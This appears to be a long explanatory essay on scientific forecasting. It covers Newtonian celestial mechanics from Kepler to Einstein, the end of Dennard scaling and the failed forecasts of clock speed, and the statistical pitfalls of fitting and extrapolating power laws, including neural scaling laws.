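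Gravitation gives the third law without such an adjustment. Suppose a planet of mass m moves at speed v around the Sun, of mass M, in a circle of radius r. Keeping it on the circle requires an inward force of mv²/r. The planet covers a distance of 2πr in a time T, so v = 2πr/T and the required force is 4π²mr/T². Gravity supplies a force of GMm/r², where G is a constant of nature. Setting the two equal gives

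T² = (4π²/GM) r³

The planet's mass cancels, which is why one rule fits every planet.

Historically, the reasoning went the other way. Christiaan Huygens had published the formula for circular motion in 1673. Combining it with Kepler's third law shows that the force must weaken as the square of the distance. Robert Hooke and later Edmond Halley asked Newton what path a planet would follow if such a force acted on it at varying distances. Newton answered in 1684 that the path is an ellipse, provided the speed is not too high, and that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times under any force directed at a fixed centre.

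The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* emphasises how unsettled Kepler's rules were in Newton's time. Newton knew of seven ways to calculate a planet's orbit, all about equally accurate, and only two used Kepler's area rule. He therefore built his theory partly on a fitted regularity, and the theory then gave astronomers a reason to choose among methods that observations could not distinguish between.

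In Kepler's third law, r³/T² is 1 for every planet, with the orbital radius r in AU and the period T in years, but nothing in the law shows what this constant depends on. In Newton's version, the constant is GM/4π², so it depends on the mass M of the central body. Kepler had noticed that Jupiter's moons follow a rule of the same form with a different constant, which he could only have found by fitting. With Newton's version, an astronomer can use that constant to calculate Jupiter's mass. The moon Io orbits at 0.00282 AU in 0.00484 years, so its r³/T² is about 0.000955. For the Earth's orbit around the Sun, the ratio is 1, so Jupiter's mass is about 0.000955 of the Sun's, or one part in 1,047.

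That mass predicts a correction to Kepler's law for Jupiter itself. Jupiter pulls on the Sun as strongly as the Sun pulls on Jupiter, so both circle their common centre of gravity. If r is the distance between them, the radius of Jupiter's own circle is only rM/(M + m). Putting this into the requirement for circular motion gives

T² = 4π²r³ / G(M + m)

Jupiter's period is shorter than Kepler's third law gives by a factor of √(1 + 1/1,047), or about one part in 2,095. A tiny body at Jupiter's distance would take 4,334.7 days to orbit the Sun, about two days longer than Jupiter's 4,332.6. Horrocks had argued that astronomers should calculate distances from periods, which they could measure more accurately. Anyone who did so with T² = a³ would place Jupiter about 0.03% too close to the Sun. Nobody in the seventeenth century could have detected this error in planetary data, but astronomers can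 calculate its size and direction from the orbit of one of Jupiter's moons.

### Comets, Jupiter and Saturn

Newton saw at once that Kepler's laws were only approximate, because gravitation makes each planet pull on all the others. In a passage he added to his 1684 tract, he wrote that the planets "neither move exactly in ellipses nor revolve twice in the same orbit". He doubted that any human mind could calculate these motions exactly, but astronomers in the following century learned to approximate them.

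Kepler had thought that comets travel in straight lines. Halley used Kepler's observations of the comet of 1607 and found that it had followed a similar path to the comets of 1531 and 1682. He concluded that all three were the same comet, moving in a long ellipse, and that it would return around the end of 1758. The comet had taken about 76.1 years to return in 1607 but 74.9 years in 1682, so a forecaster who simply repeated one of the two known intervals had no good reason to choose one over the other.

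The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut used Newton's law of gravitation to calculate the next interval. With Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, he worked out how Jupiter and Saturn had pulled on the comet over more than a century. He found that Jupiter would make this interval 518 days longer than the one that ended in 1682, and that Saturn would add another 100. In November 1758 he announced that the comet would pass closest to the Sun in the middle of April 1759, give or take a month.

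| Basis of the forecast | Closest approach to the Sun | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the 1607–1682 interval | early August 1757 | 585 days too early |
| Repeat the 1531–1607 interval | early November 1758 | about 125 days too early |
| Clairaut's calculation | mid-April 1759 | about 33 days too late |
| Observed | 13 March 1759 | |

The comet arrived after a longer interval than either of the known ones. Clairaut had estimated the extra time at 618 days, but it was 585, so his error was slightly larger than the month he had allowed. He had taken mathematical shortcuts, and he couldn't include Uranus or Neptune because nobody had discovered them yet.

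Jupiter and Saturn were a problem over longer periods. Kepler had already wondered whether their orbits were stable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. Halley compared ancient positions with modern ones and concluded that, over two thousand years, Jupiter had moved 3°49′ ahead of where steady motion would have put it, while Saturn had fallen 9°16′ behind. He corrected his tables with terms that grew with the square of the time. These terms were fitted to the data, and extending them far enough implied that Jupiter would move towards the Sun and Saturn away from it.

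Pierre-Simon Laplace found the cause in 1785. Five orbits of Jupiter take 59.3 years and two of Saturn take 58.9, so the planets keep passing each other in nearly the same parts of their orbits. Their small pulls add up in one direction for centuries. Since the match isn't exact, the pattern slowly shifts and the effect reverses. Jupiter moves 30.35 degrees a year and Saturn 12.22, so twice Jupiter's rate is 60.70 and five times Saturn's is 61.11. The difference is 0.41 degrees a year, and at that rate a full circle takes roughly 880 years. In that time Saturn swings up to about 49 arcminutes ahead of and behind its average position, and Jupiter swings up to about 20 arcminutes in the opposite direction.

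Extrapolation can make a 49-arcminute oscillation in Saturn's position look like a loss of 9 degrees. When the position is shifting fastest, the oscillation alters Saturn's speed by about a third of an arcminute per year. An astronomer who measured the speed then and assumed it stayed constant for two thousand years would misplace Saturn by more than 11 degrees.

Gravitation also fixes the ratio between the two planets' changes at about 3 to 7. Halley's figure for Saturn then implies a gain of 3°58′ for Jupiter, close to the 3°49′ he had found. Both of Halley's figures predated this calculation, so it was an explanation rather than a forecast. The reversal was closer to a forecast, although Johann Heinrich Lambert had noticed in 1773 that recent observations already showed Saturn speeding up.

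By the end of the nineteenth century, Newtonian calculations predicted the positions of planets and their moons to within about 2 or 3 arcseconds (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute). Smith estimates that these predictions were about a hundred times more accurate than those from Kepler's rules.

### Neptune and the Titius–Bode rule

By the 1840s, Uranus, which William Herschel had discovered in 1781, was about 2 arcminutes from the position astronomers calculated after accounting for the pull of the known planets. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each assumed that an unknown planet was also pulling on it, and tried to work out that planet's mass and orbit from the errors. They had more unknowns than they could easily solve for, so each began by assuming the planet's distance from the Sun.

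Both took it from a numerical pattern that Johann Daniel Titius published in 1766 and Johann Elert Bode popularised from 1772. In AU, the rule is

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury doesn't fit the sequence and simply gets 0.4. The rule also needed an empty place at n = 3, between Mars and Jupiter.

| Body | Titius–Bode rule (AU) | Actual mean distance (AU) |
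|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus (1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Uranus lay outside the range to which the Titius–Bode rule had been fitted, at twice the distance of Saturn, and the rule gave its distance to within about 2%. Twenty years after the discovery of Uranus, Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres, the largest asteroid, within about 1% of the distance the rule gave for the gap between Mars and Jupiter. An astronomer in 1840 could reasonably have regarded the rule as well tested, since it had passed more tests on new bodies than Kepler's ellipse had in 1631. But nobody knew why the rule should hold, and there is still no accepted mechanism for it.

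An explanation alone would not have made forecasts reliable either. In 1596 Kepler explained the planets' spacing by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres. This matched most of Copernicus's distances to within 5%. It also explained why there should be exactly six planets, but Herschel later discovered a seventh.

Adams first assumed that the undiscovered planet orbited at 38.4 AU, twice the distance of Uranus, and then found that a slightly smaller orbit fitted better. Le Verrier started from about the same value but later treated the distance as an unknown and concluded that it must lie between 35.0 and 37.9 AU.

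| | Adams, 1845 | Adams, 1846 | Le Verrier, August 1846 | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance (AU) | 38.4 | 37.2 | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Eccentricity | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 55 | 50 | 36 | 17 |

On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin searched for Neptune at Le Verrier's request and found it within 1 degree of the predicted position. The predicted orbit was much less accurate. Neptune's distance from the Sun was well outside Le Verrier's limits, and its mass was less than half what he had calculated. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a happy accident.

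The predicted direction was right because it depended much less on the assumed distance. Neptune's pull sped Uranus up until Uranus overtook it around 1822 and slowed Uranus down afterwards, so the timing of the change showed roughly where the unknown planet had been. The calculated orbits were also elongated so that the planet was only about 32 to 35 AU from the Sun between 1800 and 1846, and the extra mass compensated for the remaining error in distance. In other decades, the same orbits would have given much worse positions.

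Adams and Le Verrier thus took their starting value for Neptune's distance from the Titius–Bode rule. Each revision based on mechanics brought the distance closer to the true one, but much of the rule's error remained. The rule gives only distances from the Sun, so Galle could not have used it alone to work out where to point his telescope.

### Vulcan and Mercury's 43 arcseconds

In 1859 Le Verrier reported another discrepancy, in the motion of Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun. The perihelion slowly moves around the Sun, and *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) gives modern figures for the contributions to this motion as measured from the Earth. About 5,026 arcseconds a century come from a drift in the direction that astronomers use as zero, and about 532 come from the pull of the other planets. Newtonian mechanics does not explain the remaining 43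 or so. Le Verrier put this remainder at 38.

Le Verrier treated the discrepancy in Mercury's motion as he had treated the one in Uranus's, by looking for a mass that could cause it. A heavier Venus could have produced the effect, but it would also have disturbed the Earth in ways that nobody observed. He therefore proposed one or more unknown bodies inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault then reported seeing a small black disc cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier calculated an orbit of 19.7 days at 0.14 AU, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. From its apparent size, he estimated its mass at about a seventeenth of Mercury's, far too little to account for the discrepancy by itself. Astronomers looked for Vulcan during eclipses and on dates when it might cross the Sun, and several thought they had seen it, but the planet does not exist.

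The method that had found Neptune thus failed on a similar problem. Newton's theory gives a planet's motion only if the list of bodies pulling on it is complete, so an error in the forecast can mean that either the list or the theory is wrong. The error can also come from the calculation. In the 1740s, calculations from the theory gave only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns, and Clairaut proposed adding a small inverse-fourth-power term to the law of gravity. He withdrew the proposal two years later, after finding that his approximation had been too crude and that the inverse-square law was sufficient.

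Asaph Hall suggested a simpler explanation for Mercury's orbit in 1894. If gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, the ellipse would turn by the unexplained amount. Hall's only reason for choosing this exponent was that it fitted Mercury's orbit. The same law would also have turned the Moon's orbit by about an extra 140 arcseconds a century, which Ernest Brown's more accurate theory of the Moon had ruled out by 1903.

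Albert Einstein accounted for Mercury's motion in 1915 with general relativity. ThatsMaths' *Mercury's Mercurial Orbit* (2022) writes the force on a planet in his theory as

F = GMm [1/r² + (3h²/c²)/r⁴]

where c is the speed of light and h is the planet's angular momentum divided by its mass. The extra term has the same dependence on distance as the one that Clairaut had proposed and withdrawn. At Mercury's mean distance, it is about 7 parts in 100 million of the Newtonian force. It turns the orbit by 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) radians each time around, which for Mercury is 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, and 415 times 0.1035 is 43.0. Astronomers already knew every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. Le Verrier had been free to choose Vulcan's mass and distance.

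Smith argues that astronomers after Newton mostly used discrepancies to look for further forces, and that this tested the theory more severely than agreement could. A proposed source had to remove the discrepancy that suggested it and also have other effects that somebody could confirm. Astronomers could see Neptune through a telescope, but every such check for Vulcan failed. Smith also notes that the confirmed sources, and the effects astronomers attributed to them, survived the change to Einstein's theory. For example, the other planets still account for 532 arcseconds of Mercury's motion, which astronomers were able to calculate with Newtonian mechanics even though it is only approximately true.

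## Transistor scaling and the limit that device physics foresaw

Unlike astronomers before Newton, chip engineers have had both a fitted trend and a theory of causes since the 1970s. The trend, Moore's law, is the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The theory describes how a single transistor works, and in 1974 engineers at IBM used it to derive a rule for making transistors smaller, known as Dennard scaling. For about thirty years chips followed both Moore's law and Dennard scaling, and people often treated the two as one law. After about 2005, the number of transistors kept rising, but the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, did not.

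Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, recounts that Moore expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years in the 1980s. Gelsinger plotted Intel's new processors from the 4004 of 1971 to the Pentium 4 and found a doubling time of 1.96 years. Moore's law is phenomenological because it does not explain why the number of components grows. According to *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS*, Moore's early papers did not mention how the transistors behave electrically.

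### Deriving Dennard's rule

A transistor on a chip is a switch. A channel of silicon joins two terminals, and a thin insulating layer separates the channel from a third terminal above it, the gate. Current flows through the channel when the voltage on the gate exceeds the threshold voltage. This current switches the next transistor by charging its gate, and the time this takes is the delay.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink such a switch without changing the strength of the electric field inside it. Suppose an engineer divides the channel's length L and width W, the insulator's thickness t, the supply voltage V and the threshold voltage Vₜ all by the same factor k. The consequences follow from a few proportions:

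- The charge that the gate holds per volt, its capacitance C, is proportional to WL/t, so it falls by k.
- The current I is proportional to (W/L)(V − Vₜ)²/t. The ratio W/L stays the same, the squared voltage falls by k² and 1/t rises by k, so the current also falls by k.
- The delay is proportional to CV/I, so it falls by k, and the clock can run k times faster.
- The power, V times I, falls by k².

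The transistor's area, W times L, falls by a factor of k² as well. An engineer can therefore put k² times as many transistors on the same piece of silicon and run them k times faster without the chip giving off more heat. From one manufacturing generation to the next, dimensions usually shrink to 0.7 of their previous size. Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, gives the corresponding goals as a 43% higher frequency, twice the density and half the power for the same circuit.

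Dennard scaling relates a transistor's size to its speed and power, provided the voltages shrink too. Unlike Moore's law, it does not predict whether or when anyone will make smaller transistors.

### The current through a switched-off transistor

The threshold voltage has to fall with the supply voltage, because the current depends on the difference between them. If the supply falls from 1.0 to 0.7 volts and the threshold stays at 0.3 volts, the difference falls to 0.4 volts instead of the 0.49 that the rule requires. The transistor then carries a third less current than it should and switches more slowly.

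Lowering the threshold voltage increases the current that leaks through a transistor when it is switched off. The gate's voltage controls the height of an energy barrier in the channel. Electrons have a spread of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, at a rate that depends on the thermal voltage, which is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, divided by the electron's charge, or about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Cutting the leakage tenfold requires raising the threshold by at least 2.3 times the thermal voltage (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10), or about 60 millivolts.

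The 60 millivolts do not depend on the transistor's length or width, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce them. Dennard and his co-authors noted this exception to their rule in the 1974 paper itself.

Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts raises leakage in an ideal transistor at room temperature by a factor of 10^(100/60), or about 46. In real transistors, a tenfold change in leakage takes more than 60 millivolts. Borkar assumed 80 millivolts at 30°C and 100 at 100°C, which give factors of 18 and 10. These factors are smaller only because such transistors leak more to begin with. Processors run hot, and with Borkar's starting threshold of 450 millivolts and the same current at the threshold, a transistor at 100°C leaks about 13 times as much as one at 30°C.

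For a long time this hardly mattered, because thresholds were high and leakage was a tiny part of a chip's power. Borkar calculated how quickly that would change. He assumed that each generation would lower the threshold by 15% and raise the leakage per micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) of transistor width fivefold. A chip would also have 50% more total transistor width, but the lower supply voltage would offset part of this increase, so leakage power would rise about fivefold per generation while switching power stayed constant. Leakage power that began at 1% of switching power would therefore exceed it after three generations.

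### Power density at a fixed voltage

Engineers had never followed the 1974 rule exactly. The review *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) shows that the supply voltage of high-performance chips had fallen only with the square root of the channel length, so shrinking the channel tenfold lowered the voltage by a factor of 3.2 instead of ten. If the speed rose tenfold, as intended, the power per area did too.

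They say that even this slower decline ended at the 90-nanometre generation of manufacturing, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micron). By then, leakage was a significant part of the total power in hot chips with low threshold voltages. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages any further would have raised the total power needed for a given performance. *Getting Gigascale Chips* (2003) had put the practical limit where leakage reaches about half of a chip's power.

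Switching power is proportional to CV²f, where f is the clock frequency. With V fixed, the fall in C cancels the rise in f, so each transistor uses the same power in a smaller area. The table shows the effect of dividing all dimensions by k, and the last row covers four generations, over which dimensions shrink by a factor of four.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
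|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × k² | × k² | × k² |
| Clock speed | × k | × k | unchanged |
| Switching power per transistor | ÷ k² | unchanged | ÷ k |
| Switching power per area | unchanged | × k² | × k |
| Power per area after four generations | unchanged | × 16 | × 4 |

Chips had little room for such an increase. Borkar calculated that 0.6-micron chips, several generations before the break, already gave off more heat per unit area than the coil of a hot plate.

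### Warnings from engineers and forecasts of faster clocks

The warnings became more specific during the 1990s. *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power* (Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, 1995) gave a guideline for the next ten years that stressed the choice of supply voltage, with separate scenarios for high speed and low power. *MOS Scaling* (1998), an article in Intel's technical journal, called the trends of the previous decade "extremely difficult if not impossible to maintain" without new methods. *Technology and design challenges for low power and high performance* (De and Borkar, 1999) listed leakage among the main obstacles and traced it to fundamental device physics.

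In his article, Borkar assumed that the clock frequency would keep doubling each generation, the voltage would keep falling by 30% and chips would keep growing. On these assumptions, a processor's power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010. If the voltage stopped falling, the power could reach 10,000 watts.

Rising clock frequency contributed most to this growth. Dennard scaling allows a 43% rise in frequency per generation, but Intel's designers had been getting 100%, partly by dividing the work into shorter steps. According to Gelsinger, frequency rose fiftyfold in the decade when dimensions shrank from 1.0 to 0.18 microns, whereas Dennard scaling alone would have given a factor of 5.6. The clock-speed trend therefore had several causes, and extrapolating it meant assuming that all of them would continue.

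Many people did extend the trend in clock speeds. Bekker reported in December 2000 that Intel expected to build 10 GHz processors within five to ten years (1 GHz is a billion steps a second). Intel (2001) then announced that speeds would approach 20 GHz in about 2007. The industry also published a joint roadmap of its expected progress. The 1999 edition gave clock speeds up to 2005 (quoted by Design & Reuse, a trade website), and the 2001 edition's figures for later years rose to 28.8 GHz in 2016 (reproduced in Kahng, 2002).

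Processor clock speeds rose from 60 MHz in 1993 to 3.8 GHz in 2005, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006*. They had doubled every two years, but then the trend stopped. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) lists typical machines on the trend line for performance, with clock speeds of 3.2 GHz in 2004, 1.9 GHz in 2006 and 2.9 GHz in 2011.

| Forecast | Year forecast | Clock speed forecast (GHz) | Clock speed reached (GHz) |
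|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | over 0.25 | over 1 |
| Industry roadmap, 1999 | 2005 | 4.15 | 3.8 |
| Intel, June 2001 | about 2007 | nearly 20 | 2.4 |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| Gelsinger, February 2001 | 2010 | 20 to 30 | 3.1 |

The figures reached in 2007 and 2010 are for typical machines. Buyers could get somewhat faster ones, but using those instead would make little difference to the comparison. In late 2014, Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* still treated 3.8 GHz, which Intel had reached ten years earlier, as the ceiling.

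Intel's 1989 forecast erred in the opposite direction. It extended twenty years of data to predict the processor of 2000, and Gelsinger acknowledged that it had badly underestimated the gains in speed. An engineer in 2001 who remembered this would have had some reason to distrust cautious forecasts. The 1999 roadmap's figure for 2005 was only about 9% too high, so checking it that year would have given little hint that the next edition's figure for 2010 was nearly four times too high.

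### Direction, cause and date

By 2001, engineers had explained in print that voltages would stop falling at some point, and that shrinking transistors would then no longer bring higher speed without extra heat. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) confirms that power was the main reason clock speeds stopped rising as they had, and adds that the limit was partly economic, because higher power was no longer worth its cost.

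Nobody could have predicted from the 1974 paper when leakage would begin to matter. Engineers reduced the main dimensions of a transistor by a factor of about 100 between the early 1970s and 2006. The size at which leakage mattered depended on how quickly designers lowered threshold voltages, how well they could cool a chip and how much wasted power customers would accept. For this reason, Frank and colleagues (2001) concluded in *Device scaling limits of Si MOSFETs and their application dependencies* that scaling has no single end point. Memory chips, portable devices and fast processors tolerate different amounts of leakage, so each kind reaches its own limit.

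Borkar came closest to forecasting a date by combining the physics with fitted trends. His curve passes about 390 watts in late 2004, when Intel introduced a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 that it rated at 115 watts. The trends he had listed could not all last until 2010, and they didn't, but his calculation did not determine which would end. He proposed restricting the size of the chip, which would have held power at about 100 to 200 watts. Manufacturers instead stopped raising clock speeds.

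Gelsinger's 2001 paper is the clearest case of someone extending a trend despite knowing the mechanism. He plotted the power that processors would need if trends continued, called it "prohibitively large for any practical application" and wrote that business as usual would not work. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reports his warning that, without a change of design, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the Sun's surface about five years later. Yet he ended the same paper by predicting clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz for 2010.

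Intel evidently expected engineers to find a way around the power limit, which would make the two statements consistent. That November, Intel's *Breakthrough In Chip Transistor Design* (2001) set a goal of ten times the speed and 25 times the transistors with no increase in power. The announcement also described the technical barriers as ones the industry had "only recently begun to identify", 27 years after Dennard's paper.

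The physics alone therefore showed only that leakage would eventually dominate if threshold voltages kept falling. Predicting the year required measured trends, and predicting which trend would break required judging what engineers and customers would rather give up.

### Size limits that engineers passed

Physical arguments about transistors also produced forecasts that failed. The National Academies' *Appendix D Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* sorts the limits on low-power chips into five levels: fundamental physics, materials, devices, circuits and whole systems. Engineers can move the material and device limits by changing the material or the design. In 1998, *MOS Scaling* listed gate-insulator thickness among the physical limits of the technology of the time. In its later 0.13-micron process, Intel used a 1.5-nanometre insulator, which it called the thinnest in the industry,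 and gates 70 nanometres long. By August 2004, it had built working memory chips with 35-nanometre gates (Intel 2004).

Thinning the insulator created a second source of leakage, quantum tunneling, in which electrons pass through a layer only a few atoms thick. In July 2006, Dennard and his co-authors wrote that this thinning had come to an end unless a new class of materials succeeded. Six months later, Intel (2007) announced working processors with new materials in both the insulator and the gate. An insulator that holds more charge per volt can be thicker, and so leak less, while giving the gate the same control over the channel.

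Wong (2002) lists tunnelling, the placement of impurity atoms and the leakage slope among the limits that researchers cited most often, and notes that they had led to "pessimistic predictions of the imminent end" of progress. Such a prediction can easily fail if it assumes that some feature of the current design won't change. Engineers could use a thinner insulator, then a different material, and then a different transistor shape, as Intel did when it began mass-producing three-dimensional transistors in 2011.

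The 60 millivolts depend only on temperature, so no change of material or shape can remove them from a switch that works by raising a thermal barrier. Cooling reduces them, which is why Dennard and his co-authors considered running chips at low temperature. A forecaster assessing an announced limit should therefore ask which of its assumptions an engineer could change, but that question is easier to answer in hindsight. In 2001, the people best placed to answer it were predicting clock speeds of 20 GHz.

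### More transistors at nearly the same clock speed

Gelsinger had already described the alternative to a faster clock, which was to put more than one processor on a chip. His colleague Fred Pollack had noticed that a new processor design typically gave 1.4 times the performance of the previous one but took up twice the area in the same manufacturing process. Performance thus grew roughly with the square root of area. Two copies of the older processor would fill the same area and do nearly twice the work, if the work could be divided between them. Dennard and his co-authors made a similar case in 2006, calculating that, with a modest cut in voltage, two further generations would allow four times as many processors on a chip, each running about 32% faster, with no increase in the chip's power.

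Manufacturers took this route, and single processors still improved, though more slowly. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* puts the gain for programs that run one step at a time at 28-fold between 1996 and 2004. Its list of typical machines implies a gain of only 3.9-fold between February 2004 and June 2011, with a slightly lower clock speed at the end. Gains without a faster clock come from larger on-chip memories and better designs.

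The same pattern continued into the 2020s. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from a standard processor test between 2017 and 2024. Scores kept improving although clock rates had mostly stopped rising. The fitted line is straight, so it rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Intel's Core i9-14900KS of 2024 reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts, but that is only 1.6 times the figure for 2005.

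Moore's law held up much better. The Intel 4004 had 2,300 transistors (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, *CPU DB*), and doubling that number every two years from 1971 gives about 218 billion for 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced that year, has 208 billion. This comparison slightly overstates how well the trend held, because Blackwell is a graphics processor made of two pieces of silicon in one package, and each piece is about one doubling below the projection. Moore's law is also a single famous trend, and backtests across many technologies are a better guide to how often such trends last.

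The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (February 2026) argued that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because ever more transistors would have melted the chip. This is a reasonable account of the period before 2005. Since then, transistor counts have kept growing without Dennard scaling, which raises power per area, as the table of power densities shows. Holding the clock speed fixed halves this growth on a logarithmic scale but does not stop it. Designers have had to offset the remaining growth in other ways, for example by using new transistors for memory, which Gelsinger estimated to use about a tenth as much power as logic.

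## Fitting and extending a power law: the statistical errors

The forecasts of 20 GHz processors failed because chips could not get rid of the heat. A forecast can also fail because the forecaster fitted the wrong curve to good measurements, even if nothing unexpected happens.

Taking the logarithm of both sides of a power law y = a·xᵏ gives the straight line log y = log a + k·log x. A researcher measures y at several values of x, takes the logarithms of both, and fits a line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The line's slope is the exponent k, and its height at x = 1 is log a. To forecast y at a larger x, the researcher reads log y off the line and converts it back to y. The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of the variation in log y that the line accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

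### A floor that a straight line misses

Suppose the true curve is

y = 1.7 + 3x^(−0.1)

which has the shape of a neural scaling law with an irreducible loss of 1.7. A researcher who doesn't know about the floor measures y at x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and gets 4.70, 4.08, 3.59 and 3.20, with no measurement error at all. Least squares on the logarithms gives y = 4.67x^(−0.0555), with an R² of 0.998, and no point is more than 0.7% from the line. At x = one billion, the line predicts 1.48, but the true value is 2.08. The prediction is below the floor, so y could never fall that far at any x.

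The fit looks good because the curve hardly bends within the fitted range. The part of y above the floor shrinks by 21% with each tenfold increase in x, but the floor doesn't shrink, so it makes up a growing share of y. As a result, y falls by 13% in the first tenfold step and by 11% in the third. On the straight line, y falls by 12% in every step, however far the researcher extends the line.

Real training data show the same effect. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) fitted several formulas to the losses of five language models, then tested how well each formula predicted the loss with more training data. A plain power law was typically wrong by 0.6% to 1.7%, and a power law with a floor by 0.03% to 0.17%. For each model, leaving out the floor made the error about 10 to 22 times larger.

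### The trade-off between floor and exponent

Adding a floor to the formula adds a constant to estimate, and four points over three orders of magnitude do not determine it well. The table shows several curves fitted to the same four exact measurements, the last of which is a parabola fitted to their logarithms.

| Curve | Exponent | Largest misfit at the four points | Forecast at x = 10,000 | Forecast at x = one billion |
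|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, no floor | −0.055 | 0.7% | 2.80 | 1.48 |
| Floor set at 1.5 | −0.091 | 0.14% | 2.88 | 1.98 |
| True curve, floor 1.7 | −0.100 | 0 | 2.89 | 2.08 |
| Floor set at 1.9 | −0.111 | 0.18% | 2.91 | 2.18 |
| Parabola | none | 0.005% | 2.89 | 2.12 |

A higher floor with a steeper fall above it gives almost the same curve within the fitted range. If repeated training runs differed by 0.2%, a researcher could not tell a floor of 1.5 from one of 1.9. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes a similar problem in the most popular formula for neural scaling laws, which has five constants. When several sets of constants match the data equally well, the set a researcher gets depends on the optimiser. A published floor is therefore weak evidence of how good a model could ever become, even when the curve predicts the next larger run well.

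One remedy is to fit several curves together. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares optimisers and fits all their curves with a shared floor. This is reasonable if the floor depends on the text rather than on how the model learns it. Sharing the floor also makes it harder to offset a change in one curve's exponent by changing the floor.

### Weighting, counting and choosing the points

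Least squares on logarithms counts a 1% miss equally at every point, which is appropriate if random errors grow in proportion to y. If every measurement instead has the same absolute error, the fit gives the point at x = 1,000 about twice as much weight relative to the point at x = 1 as it should. Subtracting a floor of 1.7 before taking logarithms raises this to about four times. Converting back from logarithms also gives the median of the scatter rather than the mean. The difference hardly matters for points that lie within 1% of a line, but if one standard deviation is a factor of two, the mean is 27% higher than the median.

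The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that the errors in the points are independent. A single training run can supply hundreds of points, because researchers can record the loss at many checkpoints (saved states of the model during training), but these all share the run's random starting values and data order. A researcher with 100 checkpoints from each of four runs appears to have 400 measurements, but if the errors within each run are entirely shared, the formulas understate the uncertainty tenfold. The errors in Tycho's Mars comparisons from successive days were not independent either.

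Curvature is hard to see over a short fitted range. On logarithmic axes, the middle of the true curve between x = 1 and 10 is only 0.16% below a straight line through its ends, compared with 1.5% between 1 and 1,000. A short range also makes the extrapolation more sensitive to noise. Suppose the relation really were a straight line, and the researcher fitted it to four evenly spaced points. The line's typical error at x = one billion would be about 3.4 times the noise in a single point if the points covered three orders of magnitude, and about 11 times if they covered only one.

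The forecast also depends on which points are fitted. Leaving out the point at x = 1 raises the straight-line forecast for one billion from 1.48 to 1.54, and leaving out the point at x = 1,000 lowers it to 1.40. Excluding the smallest models can be right, because they may follow a different pattern from the rest. But a researcher who chooses what to exclude after looking at the fit can easily keep just the points that make the line look straight.

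Rival curves are harder to rule out, because their differences may appear only outside the fitted range. The parabola in the table matches all four measurements to within 0.005%, so the fit alone gives almost no reason to prefer the correct formula. The parabola's forecast is wrong by less than 2% at x = 1 billion, but the curve reaches its lowest value at about 200 billion and then rises. At a million billion it gives 2.23, while the true value is 1.79.

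### Clauset and colleagues' test of claimed power laws

Some power laws describe distributions, in which the frequency of things of size x is proportional to x^(−α). Researchers had often identified such distributions by plotting a histogram on logarithmic axes and looking for a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) checked this method in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* by drawing 100 values from each of three distributions, only one of which was a power law. All three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes.

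They also showed that fitting a line to the histogram can give a badly wrong exponent. For 10,000 artificial values drawn from a power law with α = 2.5, least squares on equal-width bins gave about 1.4 or 1.5. The standard error for the 1.4 estimate was only 0.05, although the estimate was off by about 1.1.

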